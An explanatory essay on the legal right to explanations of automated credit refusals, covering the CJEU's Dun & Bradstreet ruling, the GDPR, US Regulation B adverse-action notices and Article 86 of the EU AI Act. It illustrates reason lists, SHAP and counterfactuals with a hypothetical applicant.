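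Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell CK anything more. It had given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019, a federal court found that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused because it thought the company had done enough, although the company had provided nothing more since the ruling.

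A Vienna court took up enforcement and appointed an expert to decide what CK should receive. The expert's list included her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which everyone receives the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. She had good reason to check it, because the information she had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, but according to the assessment behind the refusal, she was not creditworthy even for €10 a month.

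The scoring company had to provide the explanation, even though it was the operator that had turned CK away. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, traces this duty to a 2023 judgment about the credit agency SCHUFA. In that judgment, the Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

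### What counts as meaningful information

In CK's case, the Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It can't satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and the complexity of its model doesn't relieve it of the duty.

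This is mainly a local explanation because it concerns one person's data and one result. The GDPR also calls for a global explanation. Articles 13 and 14 require a company to provide the same kind of information about the system's logic when it obtains someone's data, often before any decision has been made. At that point the company can only describe how the system works in general.

The words "actually applied" could be a problem for some common explanation methods. SHAP's figure for Ana's missed payment, for example, comes from a formula that the lender did not apply to her. A letter that named the missed payment as a reason would arguably describe the wrong procedure. The Court did not discuss any explanation method, so it is unclear whether it would agree.

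The judgment comes closest to the 2017 proposal where the CJEU writes that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. The word "could" leaves the choice to the national court, so counterfactuals aren't compulsory. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise describes such information as something that "could in particular be appropriate".

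The remark also covers more than a single counterfactual, since some variations make no difference. Ana's lender could send her this table:

| Change to Ana's file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 instead of $42,000 | 60 | Approved |
| 24 months of history instead of 18 | 65 | Approved |
| No missed payment instead of 1 | 52 | Refused |

After reading the last row, she would know not to spend her savings on the missed payment. An ordinary counterfactual lists only changes that work, so she couldn't learn from it that this one doesn't.

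The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a company's trade secrets. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and may order full or partial disclosure. Ana's table might be a reasonable compromise in such a case, because it answers her question without showing the lender's formulas.

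### American reasons for refusal

The United States has a separate duty to explain credit refusals, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days to notify someone whose completed application it has refused. The lender must either give its reasons or say that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them.

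The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". Telling Ana that she had missed the pass mark would not be enough. According to the official comments on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". More than four reasons are unlikely to help, according to the same comments. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the period was too short.

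The bureau used to offer guidance on how this duty applies to black-box models. In May 2022, it confirmed in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons even if they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). A second circular addressed whether lenders that use AI may pick reasons from the bureau's sample forms when those don't accurately describe the lender's actual reasons (CFPB, 2023).

According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents it had issued since 2011.

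In August 2026, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still required lenders to give accurate reasons and include every principal one, with no exception for complex models. Lenders no longer have the bureau's published view of how the rule applies to such models, but a lender that ticks a roughly suitable box on a form still risks breaking the accuracy requirement.

Under the comments, a lender may select the principal reasons in several ways. It may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed, and list the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. The explanation is local, but it depends on comparing the applicant with a group.

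These methods suit a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor. Ana's lender awards no points for length of history, but uses it to decide which formula to apply. If the lender compares her with other newcomers, her only shortfall is 8 points for income. Her letter would then omit her short history, which is probably a principal reason, since six more months of history would have got her the loan. If the lender uses SHAP and compares her with all its customers, the letter would list her income and history, but it might also wrongly list the missed payment, which made no difference.

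### Two answers to the same refusal

Even a good list of reasons is a different answer from a counterfactual, as three possible letters to Ana show.

| What the letter states | What Ana learns | What she doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Income; length of credit history" | Both factors that mattered in her case | How much she needs of either, or whether one would be enough |
| "Approved with $8,000 more income" | An income to aim for | That her history mattered too |
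| "Approved with six more months of history" | How much longer a history she needed | That her income mattered too |

The second and third letters would probably breach Regulation B if the lender sent either alone, because each omits a principal reason. The first letter is acceptable in the United States but would be a weak answer under the GDPR, because naming two factors hardly explains the principles the lender applied.

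The gap is wider for Ben, who also scored 52 but has 2 missed payments. With all customers as the comparison group, SHAP gives him −6 for income, −5.25 for missed payments and −2.25 for length of history. A letter could list all three and stay within the suggested limit of four. But of the three, only a higher income would get him approved by itself. Lenders should therefore add a counterfactual to the list, and Regulation B doesn't prevent them from doing so.

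### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

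The first part is about the procedure around the model. Ana could ask, for example, whether a loan officer saw her score before deciding and was free to overrule it. LIME can't answer that, and neither can any other method that works from a model's inputs and outputs. The second part calls for a local explanation, and "main elements" sounds more like a list of reasons than a counterfactual.

A piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the new right may have little practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides an equivalent right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the right. The argument is convincing for fully automated refusals, especially since the Dun & Bradstreet judgment. But if a loan officer makes a real decision and the score is just one of several considerations,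 the GDPR right may not apply, and Ana would need Article 86.

It is not entirely clear whether she can use Article 86 yet. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), said it would apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the "Digital Omnibus", which moved the obligations for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays to technical standards and national arrangements among the reasons for the change.

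The postponement does not seem to cover Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, places the postponed requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The AI Act Service Desk's version of 27 July 2026 also shows no amendment to the article. On this reading, the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a lender could argue that its model won't legally count as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until this is settled, an applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR, if it covers her case.

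### Who chooses the explanation

Under all these rules, the organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation, and it can choose a favourable one. A lender that doesn't want to reveal how it treats newcomers can tell Ana about her income and leave out her history. A lender that wants to appear to reward punctual payment can use SHAP and mention the missed payment. Organisations may make such choices in good faith, since the data scientists Krishna and colleagues studied often resolved conflicts between methods by picking their favourite. Organisations can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

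One reply is that auditors don't have to trust the explanation because they can test the model directly. Three queries would produce the table of changes to Ana's file, which shows that a letter about income alone left something out. European authorities have strong powers to obtain what they need for such tests. Article 58 of the GDPR gives each supervisory authority access to "all information necessary for the performance of its tasks", and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment requires companies to submit alleged trade secrets to the authority when someone asks for an explanation.

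The reply works well against false explanations but less well against selective ones. "Approved with $8,000 more income" is true, so it would pass any test of the model. To show that the lender chooses explanations that suit it, an auditor would have to read many letters and count, for example, how often the lender mentioned only income to people who were a few months short of two years.

If the auditor suspects that the lender's choices hide discrimination, the comparison may require data on characteristics such as ethnic origin. The European Union's AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect bias, and the Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use these systems and to other AI systems. None of the provisions discussed here requires the lender to give Ana a cohort explanation of how it treats newcomers.

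Direct testing also requires the version of the model that made the decision. If the lender has retrained it since, the auditor's queries would test a different model. Ana can't run the queries herself unless the lender lets her, so she depends on an authority or a court to take up her case. A simpler safeguard would be to prescribe the content of the letter, for instance one row for each feature with a standard change, which would leave the lender much less to choose from.

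### Evidence of compliance

Legal texts don't show how many companies comply with them. CK's case is evidence of a breach, because the federal court's finding against Dun & Bradstreet became final. It also shows how slow enforcement can be, since the CJEU was still answering questions about what the company had to tell CK more than five years after that finding. But one lawsuit can't show how common such breaches are, because cases rarely reach a court unless something has gone wrong.

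American refusal letters would be easier to study in large numbers. Lenders must always complete the section for principal reasons on the CFPB's sample form, so a regulator could quickly find letters that give none. Checking whether the reasons are accurate would take more work, because the regulator would have to change the stated factors in a sample of refused applications and resubmit them to the model that made the decisions.
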